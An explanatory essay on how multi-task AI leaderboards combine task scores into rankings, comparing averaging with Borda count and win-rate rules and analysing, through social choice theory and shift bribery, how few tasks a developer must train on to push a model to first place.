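# Manipulating multi-task AI leaderboards: averaging scores compared with counting wins

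## How a leaderboard turns many task scores into one ranking

A multi-task leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their results on a suite of tests. Each test, or task, is a dataset of questions or problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. MMLU, one of the best-known suites for language models, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard has about two dozen reasoning tasks. A model tested on a suite like these gets dozens of scores, and one model seldom beats another on all the tasks. To produce one ranking, the organisers need an aggregation rule, a procedure that uses all the scores to put the models in order.

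Different rules for combining scores can rank different models first. The rules also differ in how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to make it rank first.

### Tasks as voters, models as candidates

Every aggregation rule starts from a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each task. The entries run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. On a multiple-choice task, the entry is usually the share of questions the model got right.

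Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this table as an election in which the models are the candidates, the tasks are the voters, and the aggregation rule is the voting system. Each task ranks the models from best score to worst. The comparison is useful because researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many preferences into one decision, have studied voting systems since the eighteenth century. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, use the same set-up to study how much a developer must do to rig the result.

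An invented suite with five tasks and four models makes the rules easier to compare. T is the target model, whose developer wants a better rank.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| T | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The models' scores differ by at most 0.04 on tasks 2 to 5, but they differ widely on task 1, where T scores very poorly.

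Suppose T's score on task 1 were 0.39 instead of 0.10. T would still be last on that task, just behind C. A rule that uses only the order of the models on each task would give the same ranking. Zhang and Hardt call such a rule ordinal. A cardinal rule also uses the sizes of the scores, so T's extra 0.29 can affect the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues define a cardinal rule as any rule that is not ordinal. A rule is therefore cardinal if changing the scores could ever change the final ranking while the order of the models on every task stays the same.

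### Four rules

The arithmetic mean, the most familiar cardinal rule, adds up a model's scores and divides by the number of tasks. A gets 0.80, B gets (0.50 + 4 × 0.78) / 5 = 0.724, C gets 0.696 and T gets 0.628. T's total over the five tasks is 0.86 below A's, and 0.70 of that gap comes from task 1. Gordienko and colleagues describe the mean as the default across prominent suites, including MMLU and the older language-understanding suites GLUE and SuperGLUE.

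The median ranks models by their middle score. With five tasks, that is the third highest; with an even number of tasks, Gordienko and colleagues take the higher of the two middle scores. A has a median of 0.80, B 0.78, C 0.77 and T 0.76. Task 1 no longer affects the ranking. T's very low score there does not hurt it, because one very low score cannot move the middle of five. Critics object to this loss of information and point out that the median cannot separate models with the same middle score.

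Mean win rate is an ordinal rule. A model's mean win rate is the share of models on the list, including itself, that it equals or beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. A equals or beats all four models on every task, so its mean win rate is 1. B gets 0.75, C 0.5 and T 0.25. Zhang and Hardt count only strict wins, which, without ties, lowers every figure by the same amount (here 0.25) and does not change the order.

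The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781, ranks models by their total points across tasks. With four models, the best on a task gets 3 points, the next 2, then 1, then 0. Over five tasks, A gets 15 points, B 10, C 5 and T 0. A model's mean win rate is its average points per task plus 1, divided by the number of models. For B, this is (10/5 + 1) / 4 = 0.75. So when there are no ties, the two rules always rank the models identically, and a result about one also applies to the other.

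Pairwise majority, also ordinal, compares the models two at a time. One model ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on at least half of the tasks, which means at least three when there are five. A does better than each of its rivals on all five, so it ranks first.

Comparing each pair of models separately can fail to produce a ranking, as Borda's contemporary Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z on one task, Y, Z, X on another, and Z, X, Y on a third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each on two tasks out of three. These majorities form a cycle, so they give no ranking. For this reason Gordienko and colleagues count a model as first under pairwise majority only if it is a weak Condorcet winner, meaning that no other model beats it by pairwise majority. A easily meets this condition in the five-task suite.

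| Model | Mean | Median | Mean win rate | Borda points | Rivals beaten by majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 15 | 3 |
| B | 0.724 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 0.696 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 0.628 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

All the rules give the order A, B, C, T, as they must when every task gives that order. But they differ widely on how far T is behind. By the median, T is only 0.04 behind the leader. Its mean win rate is the lowest possible because it is last on every task, and the very small margins on four of them don't affect the win rate.

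### When the rules disagree

When tasks rank the models differently, the winner can depend on the aggregation rule. Suppose X scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on three tasks, while Y scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. X does better on two tasks, so mean win rate and pairwise majority both put it first. The mean puts Y first, 0.67 to 0.53, and so does the median, 0.7 to 0.6. If Y's score on the last task drops from 0.7 to 0.2, Y still wins that task, so the ordinal rules give the same result. But the mean now favours X, 0.53 to 0.50, and so does the median, 0.6 to 0.5. The median is therefore a cardinal rule, even though it ignores most of the scores, because its ranking can change when the order on every task stays the same.

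Real leaderboards have such cases too. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports both the Borda count and the mean over 132 multilingual tasks for twelve text embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a list of numbers that software can search and compare. The top five models come in the same order either way. Below them, multilingual-mpnet-base is sixth by Borda count with 830 points, ahead of multilingual-e5-small (784) and LaBSE (719). By mean score it is eighth, with 52.0 out of 100, behind multilingual-e5-small (55.5) and LaBSE (52.1). Its results are very uneven. It has the best average of the twelve on pair classification, which asks whether two texts are related in a given way, but it averages 52.1 on matching sentences to their translations, where the top-ranked model gets 80.1. The size of that shortfall affects the mean, whereas the Borda count depends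 only on how many models did better on each task.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

It would be convenient if one of these rules were simply the right one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, for rules based on rankings, no such thing exists. Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models. No ordinal rule can meet all of the following conditions at once:

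- No single task dictates the final order regardless of the other tasks.
- If every task ranks X above Y, the final ranking does too.
- The final order of X and Y depends only on how the tasks order X and Y, and not on which other models are listed. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule works for every possible pattern of task rankings.

No ordinal rule can have every desirable property. Mean win rate and the Borda count violate independence, so adding a new model can reverse the order of two existing ones. Pairwise majority compares any two models without reference to the rest, but it cannot always produce a ranking because of Condorcet cycles.

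Arrow's theorem does not cover the mean or the median, but Zhang and Hardt argue that cardinal rules have a related problem. Adding scores across tasks assumes that 0.01 on one task is worth the same as 0.01 on another, and economists have long doubted that similar comparisons between people make sense. If the scores on one task are much more spread out than the rest, that task can almost determine the average by itself. In the invented suite, Task 1 supplies over four fifths of T's distance from A. How bad this is depends on what the spread means. If T really does perform very badly on something important, a reader might well want the ranking to reflect it.

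The other classic result, proved by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975, concerns tactical voting, in which voters misreport their preferences to get a better outcome. They showed that when three or more candidates could each win, some voter can sometimes benefit from doing this unless one voter decides everything. As Gordienko and colleagues note, the theorem does not establish how difficult the manipulation is. Researchers have studied that question since 1989, when John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick argued that manipulation is a real threat only if a manipulator can feasibly compute what to do.

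The comparison with voting is loose here because the voters on a leaderboard are tasks, which have no preferences to misreport. The developer has the motive to manipulate the ranking, and acts like a candidate's sponsor who changes the votes. If the developer trains T on task 1 and its score there rises from 0.10 to 0.90, then task 1 now ranks T first, and that ranking is correct under the task's marking scheme. Only T's row of the score matrix has changed. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem is about dishonest voters, so it does not settle how vulnerable a leaderboard is to this kind of manipulation. But we can still ask how difficult the manipulation is, measured by how many votes the developer has to change.

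### Training on the test and training for the test

A developer can raise a model's score by training it on the test items themselves. Researchers call this contamination or leakage, and it often happens by accident, when text collected from the web includes test questions. A subtler way is to train on different items of the same kind as those in the benchmark, which Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Moritz Hardt named "training on the test task" in 2025. For example, a developer who knows that a suite contains many multiple-choice science questions can add thousands of similar questions to the training data without using any from the test.

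Training on leaked test questions and training on similar ones can both produce a gain, a rise in the target model's score on the tasks concerned. A gain moves the model up the ranking by the same amount whichever kind of training produced it. Gordienko and colleagues use the term benchmark-specific training for cases where a developer deliberately includes a benchmark's tasks in a model's training. The difference between the two kinds matters a lot for detection, because a search for copies of test questions can catch leaked items but will miss practice on similar ones. Outsiders often cannot search at all, since the companies behind the leading closed models keep their training data secret.

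The maintainers of MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, have had to deal with this. In *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) explain that they worry less about leaked test items than about training data very similar to the benchmark's tasks, especially data from the training portion of the same dataset. They ask developers to disclose what they trained on, then compute a zero-shot score, which is the share of the benchmark's datasets that the model did not train on. A model trained on one task of the five-task suite would have a zero-shot score of 80%. The embedding model e5-mistral-7b-instruct has a score of 95% on the second version of English MTEB and still performs well across its tasks. On the older version, they found that the highest-ranking models got their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and that some lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar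 material.

As a first remedy, the maintainers hid every model with a zero-shot score below 100%, but still showed models whose training data was unknown. Users complained that this punished openness, because a strong model was hidden if its developers disclosed training on a few of the datasets, while a competitor that disclosed nothing stayed visible. The maintainers dropped the blanket filter and now show the zero-shot score as context, though its accuracy depends on what developers disclose.

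Developers put up with all this, and some cheat, because a high rank is valuable. Gordienko and colleagues cite survey work that found a correlation between leaderboard rank and commercial adoption. The correlation alone doesn't prove that rank causes adoption, since a good model would attract customers anyway. But Chung and colleagues describe MTEB's leaderboard as a tool that businesses use to pick a model, and by 2025 it listed over 300 models. A business is unlikely to test that many, so a place near the top probably matters a good deal even when the scores are nearly tied.

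### Which rules leaderboards use in late 2026

Averaging is still the most common choice, though the averages have become more elaborate. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which scores new language models, is a weighted mean. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each evaluation makes up between 5% and 15% of the index. A gain of 0.20 on one of the heaviest evaluations therefore adds 0.03 to the index, while the same gain on one of the lightest adds 0.01, so a developer who trains on a few tasks to climb the ranking has reason to choose the heaviest.

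The index is cardinal as a whole, but one of those heavy components, AA-Briefcase, involves counting wins. It tests models on long office projects and compares two models' work on the same task to produce an Elo rating, the kind chess players have. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000 before including it in the average, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 0.25. It also freezes each model's rating for the index when the model joins.

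The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is cardinal as well but is not an average of scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives its ingredients as 41 separate benchmarks, and not every model has to have taken all of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assigns each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fits all of them together so that a model's expected score comes out as

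1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the expected score changes with capability around that point. Going from 20% to 80% corresponds to about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and about 13 on the steeper ARC-AGI. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses a closely related statistical model. None of the four rules describes this method, and results about how easily the mean can be manipulated do not automatically apply to it.

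MTEB has moved from averaging scores to ranking models by Borda count. Zhang and Hardt listed it among the cardinal benchmarks in 2024. In 2025, Enevoldsen and colleagues expanded it to more than 250 languages and ranked models by Borda count, with the averages shown alongside. Gordienko and colleagues name it as the most notable leaderboard to use Borda directly. However, Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov (2026), in *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings Across Learning Tasks*, call the simple average the dominant practice in work with embedding benchmarks. They took MTEB's results, kept only open models that had not trained on the datasets in question, and ranked them in 15 different ways. Only a small group of models stayed strong across task types, ranking methods and selections of datasets.

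*MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese offshoot of MTEB, covers 93 models and 22 tasks. It bases its main ranking on the mean and uses the Borda count as a check. Both rules put Google's gemini-embedding-001 first. The order near the top is still fragile, because two of the top six models typically differ by only about 0.005 on the mean. Over 22 tasks that adds up to 0.11, which a developer could in principle make up on a single task.

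HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, switched methods in the opposite direction to MTEB. It started with mean win rate because its tasks use metrics on different scales. In 2025, its HELM Capabilities leaderboard switched to the mean score, partly because a model's win rate depends on which other models are listed. HELM may not change its method again, since the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

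## Training on chosen tasks as a form of election bribery

A developer who wants a model to rank higher has to choose which tasks to train it on. In May 2026, Gordienko and colleagues formulated this choice as a mathematical problem. They proved that under ordinal rules such as mean win rate, it is identical to an older problem about elections, in which a campaigner pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings. Election researchers had already studied how hard it is to find the cheapest set of bribes, so their results also apply to leaderboards that use these rules.

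### What the developer controls

The problem starts from a finished score matrix, for which the organisers tested every model with the same procedure, regardless of how it was trained. The developer of the target model T then picks a set of tasks, S, and trains T on them. Each task has a fixed training cost, which can differ between tasks because some datasets are larger or take more computing power to train on. The cost of a task is the same however much T's score on it rises.

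Gordienko and colleagues make these assumptions about the scores:

- Only T's scores change. Every other model keeps the score it had on every task.
- Training T on a task never lowers its score on that task.
- T's scores on the tasks outside S stay exactly as they were.

The developer also chooses how much to raise T's score on each chosen task, from zero up to a maximum gain that cannot exceed 1 minus T's current score. For ordinal rules, the maximum is always large enough to put T first on the task. These assumptions favor the developer, since real training may raise a score only partly or make the model worse at other things.

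The problem is to decide, given the score matrix, the aggregation rule, the maximum gains, the costs and a budget, whether training on some set of tasks within the budget would put T first or tied for first. Anyone who can solve this for every budget can also find the lowest budget that works.

In the five-task suite from the previous section, A, B, C and T finish in that order on every task. Under Borda count, A starts with 15 points and T with 0. Training T on one task moves it to first place there, which gives it 3 points and takes 1 point from each of the other models. After three tasks A still leads, 12 points to 9, but after four T leads, 12 to 11. If each task costs 1, T therefore needs a budget of at least 4 to win.

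When every task costs 1, the lowest sufficient budget is the smallest number of tasks the developer must train on to put T first. Gordienko and colleagues call this number the robustness, k. In the example, k is 4 under Borda count. Each model on a leaderboard has its own k, which is 0 if the model is already first and infinite if training on every task would not put it first.

There are good reasons to count tasks and ignore their costs. Costs vary between developers, so a measure that included them would depend on the developer as well as the leaderboard. Contamination tools also search the training data for particular datasets, so each extra task gives them more to find. Election researchers use a similar count called the margin of victory, the smallest number of voters who would have to change their votes to change the result.

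### Why this is the same problem as shift bribery

The election problem, called shift bribery, comes from *Swap Bribery* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2018; first presented in 2009). Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a campaigner with a budget can pay voters to move a preferred candidate up their rankings, but cannot change the order of the other candidates. Each voter has a price for moving the candidate up one place, two places and so on, and a longer move never costs less than a shorter one. Elkind and colleagues also meant the problem to cover legal campaigning, where the money is spent on persuading particular groups of voters.

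The mathematics of election bribery does not require corruption. In *Prices Matter for the Parameterized Complexity of Shift Bribery*, Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015) suggest reading "bribery" as product development, university expansion or training. One of their examples is a Formula 1 season, in which about twenty races each rank the drivers and a points system combines the rankings. A benchmark suite is more like a racing season than a general election. A driver who practises hard for a few circuits can move up in those races and so change the championship standings without bribing anyone.

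The developer's costs correspond to all-or-nothing prices in election bribery. Under these prices, each voter charges a fixed amount however far the candidate moves, though the amount can differ between voters. Likewise, the cost of a task does not depend on the size of the gain.

The proof covers any ordinal rule that is monotone, which means that moving T up on a task can never lower its place in the final ranking. Mean win rate and the Borda count both qualify. Gordienko and colleagues also fix a way to break ties, so that each task puts the models in a strict order. The argument then goes as follows:

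1. Training has the same kind of effect as a shift. The other models' scores do not change, so their order among themselves stays the same on every task. T can only move up, and only on the tasks in S.
2. The developer can always push T to the top of every task in S. If second place on some task would have been enough, then first place is enough too, because the rule is monotone. It also costs the same. So if any plan with these tasks succeeds, the plan with the maximum gain on each of them succeeds at no extra cost.
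3. The campaigner is in the same position. Once a voter has taken the money, moving the candidate all the way to the top costs nothing more and cannot hurt.
4. Now compare a developer who trains on S with a campaigner who pays the corresponding voters. They spend the same amount. In both cases T ends up at the top of the rankings in S, and the other rankings do not change. An ordinal rule depends only on these rankings, so it gives the same winner in both cases.

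A training plan within budget therefore exists exactly when a set of bribes within budget exists, so a developer can use any method that solves shift bribery with all-or-nothing prices.

Gordienko and colleagues also translate elections into benchmarks to show that the developer's problem is just as hard. They create a task for each voter and give the models evenly spaced scores in that voter's order. With four candidates, the scores are 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Training on a task raises T's score on it to 1, above every other model. Every election of this kind can be written as a benchmark, so a fast method for all benchmarks would also solve all these elections quickly.

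The proof does not extend to the mean or the median, because step 4 fails. In the five-task suite, the developer could train T on task 1 until it scored 0.81, or until it scored 1.00. Either score puts T first on that task, so the two plans are the same in election terms. But T's mean would be 0.770 with the lower score and 0.808 with the higher one, and it needs at least 0.800 to catch A. Under the median, the result depends on whether T's score on each task reaches the highest median among its rivals, and T might come first on a difficult task with a score well below that. The maximum gain is still the developer's best choice under both rules, since a higher score never lowers a mean or a median, but the task rankings alone no longer determine who wins.

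### Why the cheapest plan is hard to find under Borda count

In the five-task suite it makes no difference which tasks the developer picks under Borda count, because all five rank the models identically. Usually it does matter. Here are the Borda points in another invented suite, where T is third on every task:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
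| X | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| Y | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Training on any task gives T 2 more points, so T reaches 9 after any two tasks. Training on tasks 1 and 2 moves T above X on both, which lowers X from 11 to 9 and leaves them tied for first place. Training on tasks 1 and 5 lowers X only to 10, so X stays ahead, because T already beat X on task 5. So k is 2, but a developer who starts with task 5 will need three tasks.

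It is easy to see which tasks to avoid when T has one strong rival. But when there are dozens, each ahead of T on different tasks, a choice that helps against one may be useless against another, and the problem becomes NP-hard. This means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield polynomial-time methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

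Elkind and colleagues proved that shift bribery is NP-hard under Borda count by showing that it can encode a known NP-hard problem. That problem is to decide, given 3K items and a list of triples of those items, whether some K of the triples include every item exactly once. In benchmark terms, each item becomes a rival model, and each triple becomes a task on which only those three rivals rank above T. Each such task has a partner with the order reversed, so every model gets the same total from the pair. Two further tasks put every rival above T and leave each of them 3K + 1 points ahead of T. The triple tasks cost 1 each, the budget is K, and every other task costs more than the budget.

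The developer can therefore train on K of the triple tasks. Each one moves T up three places, so T gains 3K points, one too few to draw level with its rivals. Every rival must also lose at least one point, which happens only when T overtakes it on a trained task. There are 3K rivals and T overtakes three on each of the K tasks, so it can overtake them all only if no rival appears twice, which means that any winning plan also solves the puzzle.

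This construction depends on making some tasks unaffordable, but the definition of k gives every task the same cost. *Approximation and Hardness of Shift-Bribery* (Faliszewski, Manurangsi and Sornat, 2019) proved that the problem remains NP-hard even when all costs are equal. Instead of setting high prices for the unwanted tasks, the proof places the preferred candidate so high on them that paying to raise it further would be a waste of money. Finding k is therefore NP-hard under Borda count and under mean win rate, which is equivalent to it. Gordienko and colleagues note that it is also NP-hard in general under pairwise majority.

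### Cheap plans that are easy to find

Those results are about finding the cheapest possible plan. A developer would probably accept one that costs slightly more, and such plans are much easier to find under Borda count.

Elkind and colleagues gave a polynomial-time method whose plan never costs more than twice the minimum, whatever the prices. Suppose the cheapest successful plan moves T up 30 places in total across all tasks. T gains 30 points and no rival loses more than 30, so T makes up at most 60 points on any rival. Moving T up any 60 places would therefore be enough, whichever rivals T overtakes, because T would gain 60 points itself. The method first buys the 30 cheapest places, which cost no more than the cheapest successful plan. It then buys the cheapest further places, and T needs only as many as that plan has beyond those already bought. These also cost no more than the plan.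 Because the total of 30 isn't known in advance, the method tries every possible total.

When training costs the same for every task, Faliszewski and colleagues have an even simpler method. It trains T on the task where T ranks lowest, then on the next lowest, and stops once T is first overall. This greedy method uses at most 1.5 times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. In the suite above, it uses three tasks if the first choice is unlucky, although two would be enough.

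Training on T's lowest-ranked tasks first works well because those tasks gain T the most points. If a plan includes a task on which T is 5th but leaves out one on which T is 9th, swapping them gives T four more points and gives back at most one point to any rival. So there is always a best plan that takes T's lowest-ranked tasks first, and the only difficult choice is among tasks on which T has the same rank. If that rank is third, each trained task gives T 2 points and can take 1 from a rival, so a poor choice loses at most a third of the progress, which is the source of the factor of 1.5. If the rank is 50th, the factor is 50/49, or about 1.02.

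If T has a different rank on every task, the greedy method therefore finds the exact minimum. The problem is hard only when T has the same rank on many tasks. Repeated ranks are bound to occur when a suite has more tasks than models, but even then the developer trains on only a limited number of unnecessary tasks.

Faliszewski and colleagues also proved that a polynomial-time method can get within any chosen margin of the minimum cost, even when the prices differ. The result is more impressive in theory than in practice, because to come within a fraction ε of the minimum, the method begins by trying every possible group of about 8/ε² voters. For a 10% margin that is 800 voters, and few benchmark suites have anywhere near 800 tasks. Faliszewski and colleagues suggest that the greedy method may be more practical.

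A developer who wants the exact minimum has to search for it, and the search can be easier when some part of the problem is small. Gordienko and colleagues point out that Bredereck and colleagues give an exact method that is efficient when there are few tasks. In technical terms, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of tasks. This means that the part of the running time that can grow very quickly depends only on the number of tasks, while adding models slows the search only moderately. The developer either trains on a task or does not, so a suite of 24 tasks allows about 17 million plans, and a computer can check them all. A suite of 57 tasks, the size of MMLU, allows about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Checking those at a billion a second would take over four years, so a developer would need a method that doesn't check every plan.

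A similar shortcut is unlikely to exist when the suite is large but the plan is small, say five tasks out of hundreds. Bredereck and colleagues proved that the problem is W[2]-hard in the number of voters the campaigner pays, which makes it at least as hard as finding a small collection of sets that together cover a given list of items. Most researchers think that no fixed-parameter method exists for W[2]-hard problems. A developer's exact search can therefore get rapidly slower as the plan grows. There are about 4 million ways to choose 5 tasks from 57, and about 43 billion ways to choose 10.

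The minimum cost of bribery is harder to approximate under Copeland's rule, which ranks candidates by how many rivals they beat head to head. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that, under a widely held conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, no polynomial-time method can keep the cost within any fixed multiple of the minimum. A leaderboard that used Copeland's rule would have much stronger theoretical protection than one that used the Borda count, although this protection also applies only to the worst cases.

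### Why the mean is easier

Training T does not change its rivals' means, so the developer only has to close the gap between T's mean and the highest mean, and a gain on any task helps. If all tasks cost the same, the best plan is to train on the tasks with the largest maximum gains first until the total gain is enough. In the five-task suite, T's total is 0.86 below A's. The developer could gain up to 0.90 on task 1, so training on that task alone is enough and k is 1.

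This shortcut can fail when tasks have different costs. Suppose that task 1 costs 5 and the others cost 1 each. T could gain up to 0.24 on each of tasks 2 to 5, or 0.96 in total. Training on all four closes the gap for a cost of 4, so the plan with the fewest tasks is no longer the cheapest. Gordienko and colleagues describe the general case as a covering problem, in which the developer must reach a required total at the lowest cost. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so finding the cheapest plan under the mean is no longer computationally simple. It is still one of the easier NP-hard problems, because a standard method that builds up the total step by step solves it quickly when scores have only a few decimal places. Under the median, unequal costs don't add this difficulty, because the developer picks the cheapest tasks that can lift T's score over the required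 level.

### Whether hard computation deters developers

Finding k is NP-hard under mean win rate but takes only a sort under the mean. This difference would be a strong reason to prefer mean win rate if hard computation protected leaderboards, as Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick's argument about elections suggests it might.

NP-hardness guarantees difficulty only in the worst case. Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no method is fast on every possible score matrix, but the matrix on a particular leaderboard may still be easy. Elkind and colleagues had already acknowledged the argument that NP-hardness may not be enough protection against dishonest behaviour, and they presented their results as a first step towards voting systems that really resist it.

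The exact k was easy to compute on the suites that Gordienko and colleagues tested. They computed it for 22 models on MMLU and 4,507 on BIG-Bench Hard, under the mean, the median, mean win rate and pairwise majority. For the last two rules, which are NP-hard, they used integer-programming software, which searches over yes-or-no choices and discards large groups of plans that cannot win. Computing all of the more than 18,000 values and running the statistical tests took an hour and a half to two hours on a MacBook Pro, without a graphics processor. Even if the mean and the median took no time, the two NP-hard rules averaged less than a second per value. A developer needs k for only one model, and calculating it takes very little computation compared with training the model.

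The exact search could be slower on larger suites, and with hundreds of tasks and hundreds of closely matched models, the software might not finish on some matrices. I don't expect this to help the organisers much, because the developer can use the greedy method instead, which needs no special software and has a guaranteed limit on how many unnecessary tasks it selects. A developer who doesn't mind training on more tasks than necessary can skip the calculation and train on all of them, which puts T first under all four rules, given the model's assumptions.

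The developer needs to know how the rival models score on each task, but many leaderboards publish these scores. A strong new model might also appear while T is still in training and disrupt the plan. This risk is separate from computational difficulty, and the developer can allow for it by training on a few extra tasks.

A large k can deter a developer, because training on more tasks costs more and makes detection more likely. Since k is easy to calculate, organisers can work it out for the models near the top of their own leaderboard under several rules before choosing one.

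## The case for averaging scores

A developer can put T first by mean score on the five-task suite by training it on a single task. Supporters of averaging have to admit this, but they value the mean for what it tells readers. Most people who look at a leaderboard want to know how good each model is and how far apart the models are, and a list of mean scores shows both.

### What readers get from a mean

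A model's mean score can be interpreted without comparing it to other models. T's mean of 0.628 is the chance that it correctly answers a random question from a randomly chosen task among the five. T's mean win rate of 0.25 means only that it came last among four models. If T were the only model on the list, its mean win rate would be 1, because the rule counts a model as equalling itself.

The mean also reflects the size of each difference. A beats T on all five tasks, but by only 0.04 on four of them, and a customer who would have to pay twice as much for A may not care about 0.04. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), Rodemann and Blocher point out that a method that uses the sizes of differences can avoid impossibility results like Arrow's. The mean always produces a ranking, no single task determines it, and a model that does better than another on every task always ranks higher.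 The order of two models also depends only on their own scores.

Adding a model to a leaderboard that ranks by mean score never changes the order of any two models already on it. Adding one can reverse their order if the leaderboard combines ranks instead. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects when combining rankings on accuracy, speed and answer length.

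Averaging over tasks gives each task the same weight, however many questions it has. DaytonaPhil, a user of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard for openly available models, objected to this in *Average Column*, calling the average statistically invalid and asking the organisers to remove it. They kept it, replying that they wanted an average across capabilities, with each task as one block.

The choice of weights makes a big difference on MMLU, where Gordienko and colleagues report that subjects range from 100 to 1,534 questions, out of 14,042 in total. If the organisers pooled all the questions, the largest subject would make up 11% of the score and the smallest 0.7%. With equal weights, each subject makes up 1.8%. This is fairer to small subjects, but it also means that a developer who obtains 100 leaked questions can gain as much as one who obtains 1,534.

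### Why HELM went back to the mean

Jialiang Xu, Yifan Mai and Percy Liang introduced the HELM Capabilities leaderboard in a Stanford CRFM post in March 2025. It ranked 22 models on five tasks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level reasoning), IFEval (following instructions), WildBench (conversation) and Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics). Earlier HELM leaderboards, including the one in *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), used mean win rate. Xu, Mai and Liang objected that mean win rate depends on which models are listed and is sensitive to small changes in scores that swap models' ranks.

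On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o scored 0.712, Llama 3.1 405B 0.719, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.729 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.733. With 1,000 questions, a score in this range has a standard error of about 0.014, so a different sample of questions could easily have changed the order of the four models. If GPT-4o had answered 22 more questions correctly, it would have passed the other three. Its mean score over the five tasks would have risen by 0.0044, and its mean win rate by at least 0.027.

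These two numbers are on different scales, so the second isn't worse just because it is bigger. The problem is that it depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. If no other model had scored between 0.712 and 0.734, GPT-4o's 22 extra answers would have added nothing to its win rate. If the organisers had listed ten more models in that range, the same answers would have added much more. The mean score would have risen by 0.0044 in every case.

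A small lead in mean score can still be luck. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0.674. Over five tasks, that 0.005 gap adds up to 0.025, equivalent to 25 questions on a single 1,000-question task.

HELM used the mean again for its Long Context leaderboard in September 2025 and its Arabic leaderboard in December. Long Context and HELM Capabilities have quite different tasks, but they ranked the models they shared in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be identical). This mildly supports using the mean, but counting wins might have done as well, since the top model, GPT-4.1, also had the best score on three of the five Long Context tasks.

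### How many tasks a developer needs under the mean

Under the mean, the developer should train on the tasks with the largest possible gains first, and Gordienko and colleagues turn this into an exact formula for k. Let m be the number of tasks and Δ the gap between the highest mean and T's mean. T draws level once its gains add up to m × Δ, the total deficit. With the possible gains sorted from largest to smallest as G₁, G₂ and so on, k is therefore the smallest number for which

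G₁ + G₂ + … + G_k ≥ m × Δ.

T is 0.86 behind in total and can gain 0.90 on task 1, so k is 1. B and C can also reach the top through task 1 alone. B is 0.38 behind and can gain 0.50 there, while C is 0.52 behind and can gain 0.60.

T's very low score on task 1 causes most of its deficit but does not make the ranking any safer. If training can raise T's score on a task to 1, T can always recover its full deficit on that task, because A cannot score above 1. If A scored below 1, T would also gain a lead there that offsets deficits on other tasks. Dropping task 1 from the suite would not help the organisers. T would then be 0.16 behind in total and could gain 0.24 on any of the four remaining tasks, so k would still be 1.

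If training on a task brings full marks, k also has an upper limit that is easy to calculate. T's average possible gain per task is 1 minus its mean, and the largest gains average at least that much. The developer therefore never needs more tasks than the total deficit divided by the average possible gain, rounded up. For T this is 0.86 / 0.372, which rounds up to 3. The true k is lower because so much of the possible gain is on one task.

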